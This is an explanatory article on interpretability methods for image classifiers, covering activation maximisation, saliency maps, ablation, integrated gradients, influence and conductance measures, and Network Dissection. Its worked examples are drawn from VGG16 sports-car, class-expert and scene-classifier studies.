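# Interpreting hidden units in image classifiers by causal attribution and visualisation

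## Hidden units, pictures of them and their causal effects

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital photograph and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in this arithmetic, called weights, are learned from labelled photographs. Between the pixels and the class scores, a network computes many intermediate numbers, and a hidden unit is a part of the network that produces one of them. Researchers who want to know how a classifier arrives at its scores often begin with single units. They make pictures of what increases a unit's value, and they change the value experimentally and measure the effect on the class scores.

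### From pixels to class scores

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies an eight-layer network that is small by later standards but has the usual parts. Its input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, one for each colour. The first layer slides 96 filters over the image, two pixels at a time. Each filter is a grid of weights covering 7 × 7 pixels in all three colours. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. A rectified linear function, or ReLU, then sets negative results to zero. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and a last step evens out contrast between the filters' results. The output is 96 grids of 55 × 55 numbers.

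Each grid is a channel, the map of one filter's responses across the positions of the image. A unit has a single value for a given image, called its activation. To treat a whole channel as one unit, researchers have to reduce the map to one number, such as its maximum, mean or sum. The same reduction works in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For example, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) picks one hidden dimension and aggregates its values over all the patches.

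The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its activation. For one position in a first-layer channel, before pooling, it is the 7 × 7 patch under the filter. Pooling takes the largest value in a 3 × 3 block. Neighbouring values in the block come from patches two pixels apart, so the field after pooling is 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 pixels wide. Neighbouring pooled values are four pixels apart, so a second-layer filter five values wide would have a field 11 + 4 × 4 = 27 pixels wide. Deeper channels have wider fields and respond to more complex patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole dogs and keyboards in layer 5.

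The fifth layer ends in 256 channels of 6 × 6 numbers. The network strings these 9,216 numbers together and passes them through fully connected layers, where every unit takes a weighted sum of all the units below it. The final layer yields one number per class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function named softmax converts the logits S into probabilities:

P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(k), with the sum over all classes k.

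The distinction between logits and probabilities matters because a class can gain probability without gaining any evidence of its own. If two classes have logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the second logit then falls to −2, the first class's probability rises to 0.98, although its logit has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for this reason, and got worse pictures when they tried probabilities.

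### What excites a unit, and what the unit changes

When people say that a unit "detects" wheels, they may mean that wheels in the image increase its activation, or that the classifier relies on the unit to find wheels, so that the score for "car" would be lower without it. Either claim can be true without the other. The first is about the part of the network from the pixels to the unit, and the second is about the part from the unit to the logits.

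Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded, for each position of the square, the probability of the correct class and the total activation of the layer-5 channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. Covering a pomeranian's face lowered both. In a photograph of a car, however, the strongest channel responded to text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, which contained several objects, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the classifier depended on a dog. These few examples show that the most active channel is an unreliable guide to what the class score depends on. They do not isolate the text channel's own contribution, because a grey square disturbs every unit whose receptive field it enters.

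*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the evidence behind them. Recording which inputs go with a high activation establishes an association, but learning what the unit does requires intervening by changing the activation and measuring the output. The paper's examples come from language models, where a written description of a unit may predict very well when it will be active without confirming its causal role. The same reasoning applies to image classifiers.

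### Pictures of what excites a unit

The simplest way to picture what a unit responds to is to run a dataset through the network, rank the images by the unit's activation, and display the highest-ranked ones, called the unit's top-activating images. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) were not satisfied with this method because it gives no rule for how many images to keep or how to combine them, and because often only part of each image accounts for the activation and the method doesn't show which part.

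Zeiler and Fergus (preprint November 2013, published 2014) showed the nine top-activating patches for each channel, along with reconstructions of which parts of each patch had activated it. To make a reconstruction, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, down to the pixels, so that only the structures behind the chosen activation appeared. For one layer-5 channel, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed the grass in the background of all of them. Someone who saw only the photographs would probably have tried to name the channel after the objects in the foreground.

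Erhan and colleagues had a different remedy: stop searching the dataset and construct the image. They looked for the input x that maximises the activation a(x) while the length of x, as a vector of pixel values, stays fixed. The method, activation maximisation, begins with random pixels and repeats one step:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

The gradient ∂a/∂x gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation rises as that pixel's value rises. The step size η is a small positive number. The procedure is much the same as training a network, except that it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. The result is a synthetic image that excites the unit, called a feature visualisation.

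A first-layer unit shows why the image's length needs a limit. Before the ReLU, the unit's activation is a weighted sum of pixels, so the gradient is the list of weights. Doubling every pixel value doubles this sum, so without a limit the search would never end. With two pixels and weights 3 and −4, the best image of length 1 is (0.6, −0.8), which is proportional to the weights and gives an activation of 5. Activation maximisation therefore returns the filter for a first-layer unit. Deeper units have no single filter, and for them the method shows something that can't be read directly from the weights.

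Erhan and colleagues tested it on deep belief networks and stacked autoencoders, two designs that learn from unlabelled images, using 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They started from nine random images for each unit and, to their surprise, most led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it came from. In larger networks, some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things, so one synthetic image cannot show everything such a unit responds to.

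Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes. Starting from an image of zeros, they maximised a class logit minus a penalty on the size of the pixel values. The same method can be used for a hidden unit by maximising its activation instead of the logit. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that optimising raw pixels tends to produce fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but is meaningless to people. They avoid much of this noise by adjusting the image's spatial frequencies instead.

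Simonyan and colleagues also introduced the gradient saliency map, which is computed for a single photograph. They approximate the logit near that photograph by a linear function of the pixels, whose weights are the gradient ∂S/∂x. A single backward pass computes this gradient. The map shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute value of the gradient across the three colour channels. Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the logit most. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the map does not show whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the logit. A map for a hidden unit uses the gradient of the unit's activation instead.

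Such maps tend to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues turned theirs into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had not trained their network on bounding boxes. A map only marks regions of the image, however, and a person has to recognise that a bright region is, for example, a wheel. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) therefore classes these maps as implicit explanations.

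### The network as a causal model

A network is unusually convenient for studying the second question, what a unit does to the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in one sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. They have every weight and every function and can measure and set any activation exactly, which nobody can do with an economy or a brain.

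Geiger and colleagues define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable: a function that fixes its value given the others. A network fits the definition as it stands. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a small example with input X, two hidden layers and output Y:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. For instance, setting one unit of H₂ to zero leaves f₁ and f₃ unchanged, and the network recomputes Y from the altered H₂. The result is deterministic once the photograph and the intervention are fixed, so running the network on the same photograph with and without the intervention shows the intervention's effect directly. A medical trial, by contrast, can only estimate how a treated patient would have fared without the drug.

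Researchers know the millions of multiplications in a network but lack a description of them that a person can follow. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the common explanation methods as simplified causal models. A gradient saliency map replaces the whole network with a linear function. Feature visualisation by activation maximisation keeps only the path from the image to one unit and searches for the intervention on the image that raises the unit's activation most. On this view, activation maximisation is a causal experiment, but it does not test the unit's effect on the network's output.

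These effects hold inside the network. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, state that they look for the causal influence of an input on a learned function and do not try to discover which features in the data cause which. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed which pixels accounted for a classifier's score on a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, and some of those pixels were on a leaf. The leaf contributes to the score, but no experiment on the network can show whether leaves attract butterflies.

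### Ablation, gradients and integrated gradients

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a fixed value, often zero, and measures how much the output changes. The choice of value affects the result because an intervention can push activations outside the network's normal range, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) demonstrate in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that twelve language-model neurons, selected for their effect when set to zero, had almost no effect when their activations were replaced with values from other questions.

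A measure that takes less computation is the gradient of the output y with respect to the activation z, written ∂y/∂z. It gives the unit's influence, which is how sensitive the output is to a small change in the unit. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) distinguishes influence from attribution, the share of an output, or of a change in it, that a method credits to a pixel or a unit.

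A hidden unit can be highly active on an image without affecting a class's logit. Suppose the logit depends on two hidden units through the formula y = 0 × z₁ + 2 × z₂, and a photograph gives z₁ = 9 and z₂ = 1, so y = 2. The first unit is nine times as active as the second, but its outgoing weight is zero and it has no other route to the logit. Its gradient is therefore zero, and ablating it leaves y unchanged. Ablating the second unit reduces y from 2 to 0. The first unit's top-activating images might all show wheels, and wheels might indeed be what activates it, but it would still have no effect on this class's logit. It could still have a large weight on another class.

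The second case adapts an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Let

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − z)

and suppose that z = 2. Then 1 − z is −1, the ReLU turns it into 0, and y = 1. The output rises with z until z reaches 1 and is flat from there on, so at z = 2 the gradient is 0. By that measure the unit has no influence. Yet setting z to 0 makes the ReLU return 1 and brings y down to 0, a loss of the entire output. Neither result is wrong. A small change in z really has no effect at this point, and removing the unit really has a large one. Anyone who ranked units by gradient alone would overlook this unit. Ablation can overlook it too if the replacement value is badly placed: with z set to 1.5, y remains at 1.

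Sundararajan and colleagues devised integrated gradients for inputs in this situation. The method needs a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the actual input x in a straight line and accumulates the gradient along the way. For pixel i and output F,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. For the toy unit the baseline is 0 and the path is z = 2α. The gradient is 1 during the first half of the path, while z is below 1, and 0 during the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the same amount that y lost when z went to 0.

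Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference in output between the input and the baseline. With a single variable, the attribution must therefore equal the effect of setting that variable to its baseline. With several variables, the effects of separate ablations need not add up to the total difference. Suppose y is the smaller of two activations, 1 and 3. Setting either activation to zero lowers y by 1, so the two effects add up to 2, although y was only 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero assign the whole 1 to the smaller activation. A rival method from the economics of cost sharing assigns ½ to each, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

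To carry the method from pixels to hidden units, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined conductance, the flow of attribution through a unit. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then proved that conductance equals path integrated gradients on the hidden layer, which makes it much easier to compute. The word "path" covers one complication. While the image moves in a straight line from the baseline, a hidden unit's activation may rise, stall and fall, so the fixed distance gives way to the unit's rate of change at each moment:

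∫₀¹ (∂y/∂z)(dz/dα) dα

Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with axioms. If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive some credit, which plain gradients fail to give in the toy case. Two networks that compute the same function must receive the same attributions. The straight-line method is the only path method that satisfies these axioms and a few further conditions, including equal credit for inputs that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is more reserved about what this proves, observing that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

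Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that integrated gradients make the credit for one variable depend on the values of the others. In their example, y = ab and the baseline is 2 for both variables. With a = 3, integrated gradients credit about 3.5 to a when b = 5 and about 51 when b = 100, which they call misleading. Their own measure averages over the other inputs. But the effect of a on a product does depend on b. Lowering a from 3 to 2 reduces y by 5 when b = 5 and by 100 when b = 100. An explanation of a single photograph should include that dependence, while an average is better for describing a unit's role across many photographs.

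None of these numbers describes what the unit responds to. Channel 217 of the fifth layer may have the highest attribution for "car", but it could be responding to wheels, lettering or the road. Pictures can narrow that down, but they cannot show that the class score depends on the channel, because the unit with the zero weight would yield equally convincing pictures of wheels.

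## The units that separate sports cars from convertibles in VGG16

Pictures of a unit cannot show that the output depends on it, so it makes sense to find the units that affect the output first, and then make pictures of only those. Klas Leino and colleagues describe this approach in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. Their main example is VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. ImageNet has separate classes for sports cars and convertibles, and Leino and colleagues looked for the units that lead VGG16 to predict one rather than the other.

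Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, had already tried a simpler combination of ranking and visualisation on a VGG16 network trained to detect people in photographs. They made 50 slightly noisy copies of a photograph and ranked units by how strongly their activations correlated with the output across the copies. They then traced the top five units in each of seven layers back to patches of the photograph. On five test photographs, 93% of the patches contained part of a person. Ranking units only by the sum of their outgoing weights gave 94%, so this test can hardly distinguish a good ranking from a poor one. Correlation is also weak evidence that a unit affects the output, because the noise changes every unit at once. Leino and colleagues used gradients instead.

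### Distributional influence

Their measure, distributional influence, requires three choices. The first is a slice, a place to cut the network in two, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The function h takes the image x and computes the activations z of one layer, and g computes the output from z. The second choice is the quantity of interest, which is the number f to explain. It could be the score for "cat", or the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog". The third is the distribution of interest P, which fixes the images to average over: a single photograph, all the photographs of one class, or a whole dataset. The influence of unit j is then

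χⱼ(f, P) = ∫ ∂g/∂zⱼ P(x) dx, with the gradient taken at z = h(x).

For a finite set of photographs, the integral is an ordinary average. The researcher runs each photograph through the network, computes the gradient of the quantity of interest with respect to the unit, and averages the gradients. If the gradients for three photographs are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the influence is 0.2. If they are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, the influence is zero, although the unit affects the output on all three.

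The gradients used in saliency maps are a special case, in which the slice is at the pixels and P is concentrated on a single photograph. If P is instead spread evenly along the line from a black image to the photograph, the result is the average gradient. The integrated gradients method multiplies this average by each pixel's difference between the two images.

There are other ways to summarise gradients, such as their maximum or their average size regardless of sign. Leino and colleagues justify the plain average with axioms, three of which concern the inputs of a function:

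- Linear agreement: if the function is a weighted sum, the influence of each input is its weight.
- Distributional marginality: if two functions have the same gradient for an input at every point that P covers, the input has the same influence in both. The functions' behaviour on images outside P makes no difference.
- Distribution linearity: the influence over a mixture of image sets is the weighted average of the influences over the separate sets.

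The average gradient over the distribution is the only measure that satisfies all three. If the gradient of f for pixel i is 3 at a single photograph, it matches the gradient of the simpler function 3xᵢ. Pixel i has influence 3 in that function by linear agreement, so by distributional marginality it also has influence 3 in f at that photograph. Any distribution is a mixture of single photographs, so by distribution linearity the pixel's influence over the distribution is the average of its gradients at those photographs.

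Two further axioms extend the result to hidden units. Slice invariance requires a unit's influence to depend only on how the unit gets its value and how the output depends on that value, however the researcher divides up the rest of the network. Preprocessing requires that if one input is predictable from the others and a hidden unit computes it from them exactly, the unit has the influence that the input would have had. With both axioms, a hidden unit can be treated as another input alongside the pixels, so the earlier proof applies to it.

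The axioms rule out some alternative measures. For example, averaging the gradient's absolute value would give a weight of −2 an influence of 2, which violates linear agreement. But the axioms don't prove that a unit's importance is a gradient, because linear agreement already assumes this. A unit with an outgoing weight of 2 has influence 2 whether its activation is 0.01 or 1,000. Anyone who thinks the larger activation should count for more will reject both the axiom and the theorem that depends on it.

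### The hard top

Leino and colleagues compared the two kinds of car using the softmax output for "sports car" minus the softmax output for "convertible" as their quantity of interest. They cut the network at conv4_1, the eighth convolutional layer. A unit ranks high if a small increase in its activation raises this difference. A unit that raises both outputs equally, as a wheel detector might, has no influence on the difference.

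They then visualised the top two units on a photograph of a sports car. For each unit, they computed the gradient of its activation with respect to every pixel in each colour channel and scaled the photograph's pixels accordingly. The pixels that affect the unit stay visible and the rest go dark.

When the quantity of interest was the output for "sports car" alone, the pictures of the top two units showed a wheel and the side of the car, which any car has. With the comparative quantity, the picture of the top unit showed the car's hard top. Leino and colleagues also visualised the most influential channel for a set of photographs labelled "sports car", and in most of them the visible region included the car's top. This agrees with how a person would describe the difference between the classes.

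A plain saliency map could not have separated these parts. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output for pixel i is a sum over all the units in the layer:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂g/∂zⱼ)(∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

The saliency map shows only the total, whereas the picture of one unit shows ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ for that unit. Leino and colleagues considered the unit pictures better localised than the saliency map. Some of this localisation is due to the choice of layer. A single position in conv4_1 has a receptive field of only 60 × 60 pixels with VGG16's 3 × 3 filters and 2 × 2 pooling, about 7% of a 224 × 224 image, so a picture of one position will be local whatever the unit responds to.

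Using softmax outputs also complicates the ranking, because a class can gain probability while its own logit stays the same. With probabilities of 0.6 for "sports car", 0.1 for "convertible" and 0.3 for a third class, a unit that slightly lowers only the third class's logit raises the probability of "sports car" six times as much as that of "convertible". The unit then seems to favour sports cars over convertibles. Using the difference between the two classes' logits would avoid this. Softmax gradients also shrink as one class's probability approaches 1. With only two classes, the same small change in the logits changes the difference between their probabilities about 25 times as much when one class has a probability of 0.5 as when it has 0.99. The average therefore mainly reflects borderline photographs, which may be reasonable when the aim is to find what separates two classes.

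The gradient is evidence that the top-ranked channel affects the comparison. The evidence for naming it "hard top" is much weaker, because it comes from looking at a few photographs. The top of a car also contains a windscreen, reflections and a long curved edge against the background. A channel that responded to curved edges in general might give the same pictures, because sports cars tend to have such an edge in the same place. Leino and colleagues did not report painting out the roofs or testing convertibles with the roof closed. They also did not ablate the channel to see whether VGG16 would then classify sports cars as convertibles.

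### Class experts

Leino and colleagues did intervene on units elsewhere in the network. They set the 4,096 units in VGG16's first fully connected layer to zero one after another, starting with the most influential, and tracked the output for the predicted class. For five randomly selected classes, the output fell almost as fast when they ranked the units by average influence over the class as when they ranked them separately for each photograph. When they removed pixels in order of their integrated gradients, the class average did much worse than the individual rankings. This makes sense because a pelican can be anywhere in a photograph, while the fully connected units that respond to it may be the same each time.

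They then turned the procedure round and kept only the influential units. For a given class, they kept the α units with the largest positive influence and the β units with the most negative influence, and set the others to zero without retraining. They used the remaining network, which they call an expert, as a yes/no classifier that says yes when the class gets the highest output. For comparison, they built experts from the units with the highest average activation on the class. Recall is the share of the class's images that a classifier recognises:

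| Class | Original network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

Precision, the share of yes answers that are correct, was 1.0 throughout. Influence did better than activation in every class, and the gap was wider for small experts. Leino and colleagues could match the original network with as few as 1% of the units when they chose by influence, but needed at least half the layer when they chose by activation. Experts made of about 1% of the units, chosen by activation, recognised nothing. In the preprint, the activation column of this table is zero for all five classes, so the comparison depends heavily on how many units each method may keep. Activation did worse partly because a ReLU unit's activation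 is never negative, so it can't show whether the unit counts for the class or against it.

The recall figures for the experts are probably too high. Leino and colleagues tried many values of α and β for each class and kept those with the best recall. They describe no separate set of images for this choice, so they apparently tuned the numbers of units on the same images they used for scoring. The activation experts also benefited from a search, but the original network did not.

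For one class they published the whole search, 156 combinations of α and β, each with its F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall, and it can be written as

F1 = 2 × hits / (images flagged + images of the class)

which makes it possible to work back to the counts. The lowest scores above zero are .028, .055 and .081. These equal 2/72, 4/73 and 6/74, the scores for one, two and three hits among 71 images with no false alarms. (ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the scoring images were not simply that set.) On the same reckoning, four of the combinations come out as follows:

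| Units kept (positive + negative influence) | F1 | Hits out of 71 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | .685 | 37 | 0 |
| 32 + 0 | .837 | 64 | 18 |
| 256 + 0 | .648 | 71 | 77 |
| 512 + 512 | .944 | 67 | 4 |

Keeping only the units that favour a class makes the network more likely to assign that class to an image, both rightly and wrongly. The units with negative influence are needed to limit false alarms. Part of the experts' success may also have a simpler explanation. The original network made no false alarms but missed nearly half the images of the class, so it gave too few positive answers as a yes/no classifier. Adding a constant to the class's logit might also have raised its recall, but Leino and colleagues did not make that comparison.

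An experiment in the preprint is evidence that this isn't the full explanation. Leino and colleagues trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. The mildest grade shows only tiny spots called microaneurysms. The network recognised about 15% of the eyes with this grade, and an expert made by selecting influential units did better. They then blurred all the images slightly, which removed the spots, and trained a second network. It never assigned the mildest grade, and they found no set of influential units that did, even when they allowed more false alarms. Selecting units evidently can't create an expert for a class the network has learned nothing about.

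Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, ran a similar experiment on ResNet-152, another ImageNet classifier. They ranked its units by average conductance on training images of lemons, but measured accuracy on test images. Removing the highest-ranked units first quickly destroyed the network's ability to recognise lemons. When they removed the lowest-ranked units of an early convolutional block first, the network soon became very accurate on lemons, but its median accuracy over all classes fell below that from random removal. So the effect does not depend on using the same images for ranking and scoring. The loss on other classes again suggests that the network had become more likely to predict "lemon".

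### Sensitivity or credit

Conductance comes from Dhamdhere and colleagues, who worked at the same time as Leino and colleagues and criticised their measure. For an image x, a baseline x′ and an output F, the conductance of unit z is

Cond(z) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂z)(∂z/∂xᵢ) dα

Conductance adds up, over all pixels, the part of each pixel's integrated gradient that passes through the unit. Shrikumar and colleagues derived an equivalent form that takes small steps from the black image to the photograph, multiplies the gradient with respect to the unit's activation by the change in that activation at each step, and adds up the products. Influence over the same series of images averages the gradients without multiplying them by the changes in activation.

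Dhamdhere and colleagues want the conductances of the units in every hidden layer to add up to the whole change in output, a property called completeness. Influence lacks this property, and they show with a tiny network that it can even have the wrong sign. The network has one hidden unit, z = −x, and its output is y = z. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The hidden unit's conductance is −1, which is the whole change, but its influence is +1.

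Leino and colleagues answered that they found this insistence on completeness "difficult to get behind". Influence measures sensitivity, and in the tiny network a small increase in z would raise the output, whereas conductance measures credit, and z brought the output down because z fell. They added that even measures of credit need not be complete. Game theorists have two well-known indices of a voter's power, only one of which is complete, and the choice between them depends on how independently the voters act. They also noted that credit depends on a baseline, which may be badly chosen, and that integrated gradients use intermediate images unlike those the network normally receives. They suspected that both kinds of measure would be useful.

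Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared the measures on an Inception network with 5,484 filters, using 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph they took the ten highest-ranked filters, ablated them one at a time, and correlated each measure with the resulting drop in the top class's logit. The correlation was highest for the gradient multiplied by the activation, at 0.92, compared with 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for influence and 0.07 for activation. They warn that the 0.92 is partly an artefact, because ablating one filter is much like taking a gradient step as long as its activation. The result for influence calls for the same caution, because ablation removes all of a filter's activation and so favours measures that take the size of the activation into account.

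In a second result that is harder to dismiss, removing an average of 3.7 filters, in order of conductance, was enough to change the network's prediction. Removing the ten filters with the highest influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 photographs. Conductance was clearly better at finding filters whose removal changes this network's prediction.

Activation also came last when Dhamdhere and colleagues used the measures to choose filters for a new classifier. They took four groups of five classes, chose filters using about 30 images per class, and trained a linear classifier on the filters' outputs. With five filters, average accuracy on other images was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for influence and 47% for activation. This test shows which filters carry information about a class, but not whether the original network used them. It still adds to the evidence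 that a highly active unit need not be important.

Completeness fixes only the total credit for a layer, but a researcher usually wants to know about a few units. Shrikumar and colleagues set a tenth of the units in a layer of a digit classifier to their baseline values and compared the change in output with the sum of those units' credits. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the plain gradient times the unit's change, which doesn't satisfy completeness. It was 145.7 for DeepLIFT, a faster method that compares activations with those on a baseline image.

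A unit can also have negative credit even though setting it to zero on the photograph would remove the entire output. Let y = z₁z₂, with both activations at zero on the black image. On the way to the photograph, z₁ first rises to 2, then z₂ rises to 1, and finally z₁ falls to 1, so the output ends at 1. The credit of z₂ is 2, because it rose by 1 while its gradient was 2. The credit of z₁ is −1, because its rise had no effect while z₂ was zero, and its fall reduced the output by 1. The credits add up to 1, as they should.

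The axioms don't settle the matter in favour of credit either. Sundararajan and colleagues had claimed that only path methods, the family that includes integrated gradients, satisfy completeness and three other axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this claim, as usually understood, is false. It relied on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that costs never fall as demand grows, but a network's output can fall as an input rises. The theorem holds for a large class of networks if one adds the axiom that no input may receive negative credit when the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the image. Conductance can violate this axiom when the hidden units are treated as the inputs, as with z₁ above. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives integrated gradients from other sets of axioms.

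The hard-top picture shows which pixels affect the unit, but not how much those pixels contribute to the output through it. Conductance can measure this. Lundstrom and colleagues restrict the sum over pixels in the conductance formula to one patch of the image, which gives the credit that passes from the patch through the unit to the output. They tried this on a photograph of two traffic lights, with the patch around the right-hand one. When they set to zero the 1% of units in a convolutional layer with the most credit from the patch, the integrated gradients moved to the left-hand light and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. When they instead chose the 1% by conductance for the whole image, the integrated gradients scattered over the picture and the confidence fell to 0.939. One photograph is not much evidence, but an experiment on the units, as well as a picture, supports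 the link between them and the region.

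## Removing object-detecting units from a scene classifier

Leino and colleagues chose the name "hard top" for their channel by looking at a few photographs. Network Dissection instead measures how well the regions where a unit is active overlap with the regions that show a given object. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied it to a scene classifier in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, then removed units to see which scenes the classifier could no longer recognise.

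The classifier is a VGG16 network trained on Places365, a collection of 1.8 million photographs in 365 classes such as "ski resort" and "bedroom". It classifies 53.3% of new photographs correctly, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. The training photographs are labelled only with the scene, not the objects in it. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) had already reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that such networks still develop units that respond to particular objects, since scenes are made up of objects.

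### Scoring the match between a unit and an object

A channel in the last convolutional layer of this network is a map of 14 × 14 activations. Bau and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the photograph by interpolation. They then find the threshold that only 1% of the channel's activations exceed, counting all positions in all photographs. The positions above the threshold form the unit's mask. A separate segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to each of 1,825 concepts, which include objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union of the two masks:

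IoU = pixels in both masks / pixels in at least one mask

If the unit's mask has 400 pixels, the concept's mask has 500 and they share 100, then 800 pixels lie in at least one of them and the IoU is 100/800 = 0.125. Bau and colleagues count the pixels over the whole validation set, not photograph by photograph. They label each unit with its highest-scoring concept and disregard matches with an IoU below 0.04.

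That cut-off is stricter than it looks for some concepts, because the unit's mask always covers 1% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of them, a unit whose mask lies entirely inside the concept still scores only 0.2. If a concept covers more than a quarter of all pixels, no unit can reach 0.04. Scores for different concepts are therefore hard to compare. The segmentation network also makes mistakes, and its average IoU for objects is only 23.4%.

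The 512 units of the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 51 kinds of object, more than any other layer, along with 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched only 28 kinds of object but slightly more parts, 25. These figures count distinct concepts, and the number of matching units is higher because several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", have more than one unit.

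Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested an earlier version of the method, which used a 0.5% threshold and images labelled by people. Raters judged whether a unit's label described the image patches that activated it most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people. These percentages cover only the units that people could interpret consistently, about three quarters of the last layer.

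The 2017 experiments also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. A random rotation replaces the 256 units of a layer with 256 weighted mixtures of them. This loses no information, because the next layer could undo the rotation. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Evidently the matches depend on the individual units, and most other directions in the same layer would not produce them.

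Unit 150 of the scene classifier matches airplanes, with an IoU of 9%, although no scene class is called "airplane". A threshold on the unit's peak activation separates the two airplane classes in ImageNet from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, on photographs the network had not seen in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane photographs above the threshold and the share of other photographs below it.

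Researchers disagree about whether that makes the unit an airplane detector. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined an AlexNet unit that responds to monarch butterflies. Of its 60 top-activating images, 59 show monarchs, and at the best threshold its balanced accuracy works out to 91%, higher than that of the airplane unit. But Gale and colleagues found that more than 99% of the photographs above that threshold show something else. Only 1,241 of the 721,536 photographs show monarchs, so if a tenth of the others crossed the threshold, they would outnumber the monarchs by 58 to one. A threshold that admits only the top 60 photographs avoids nearly all the false alarms but misses 95% of the monarchs.

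Gale and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers contain no object detectors. The same figures are also consistent with the milder conclusion that the unit carries a good deal of information about monarchs but can't identify them alone. It doesn't have to, because the later layers combine its output with that of thousands of other units.

Their result for buses is harder to explain away. They took the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. Buses made up less than three quarters of each unit's 60 top-activating images, and at least one unit had no images from a bus class among its 60. Some of those photographs may contain a bus in the background. Still, the unit that overlaps best with buses in its network can have top-activating images that a person would never label "bus".

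### The units behind "ski resort"

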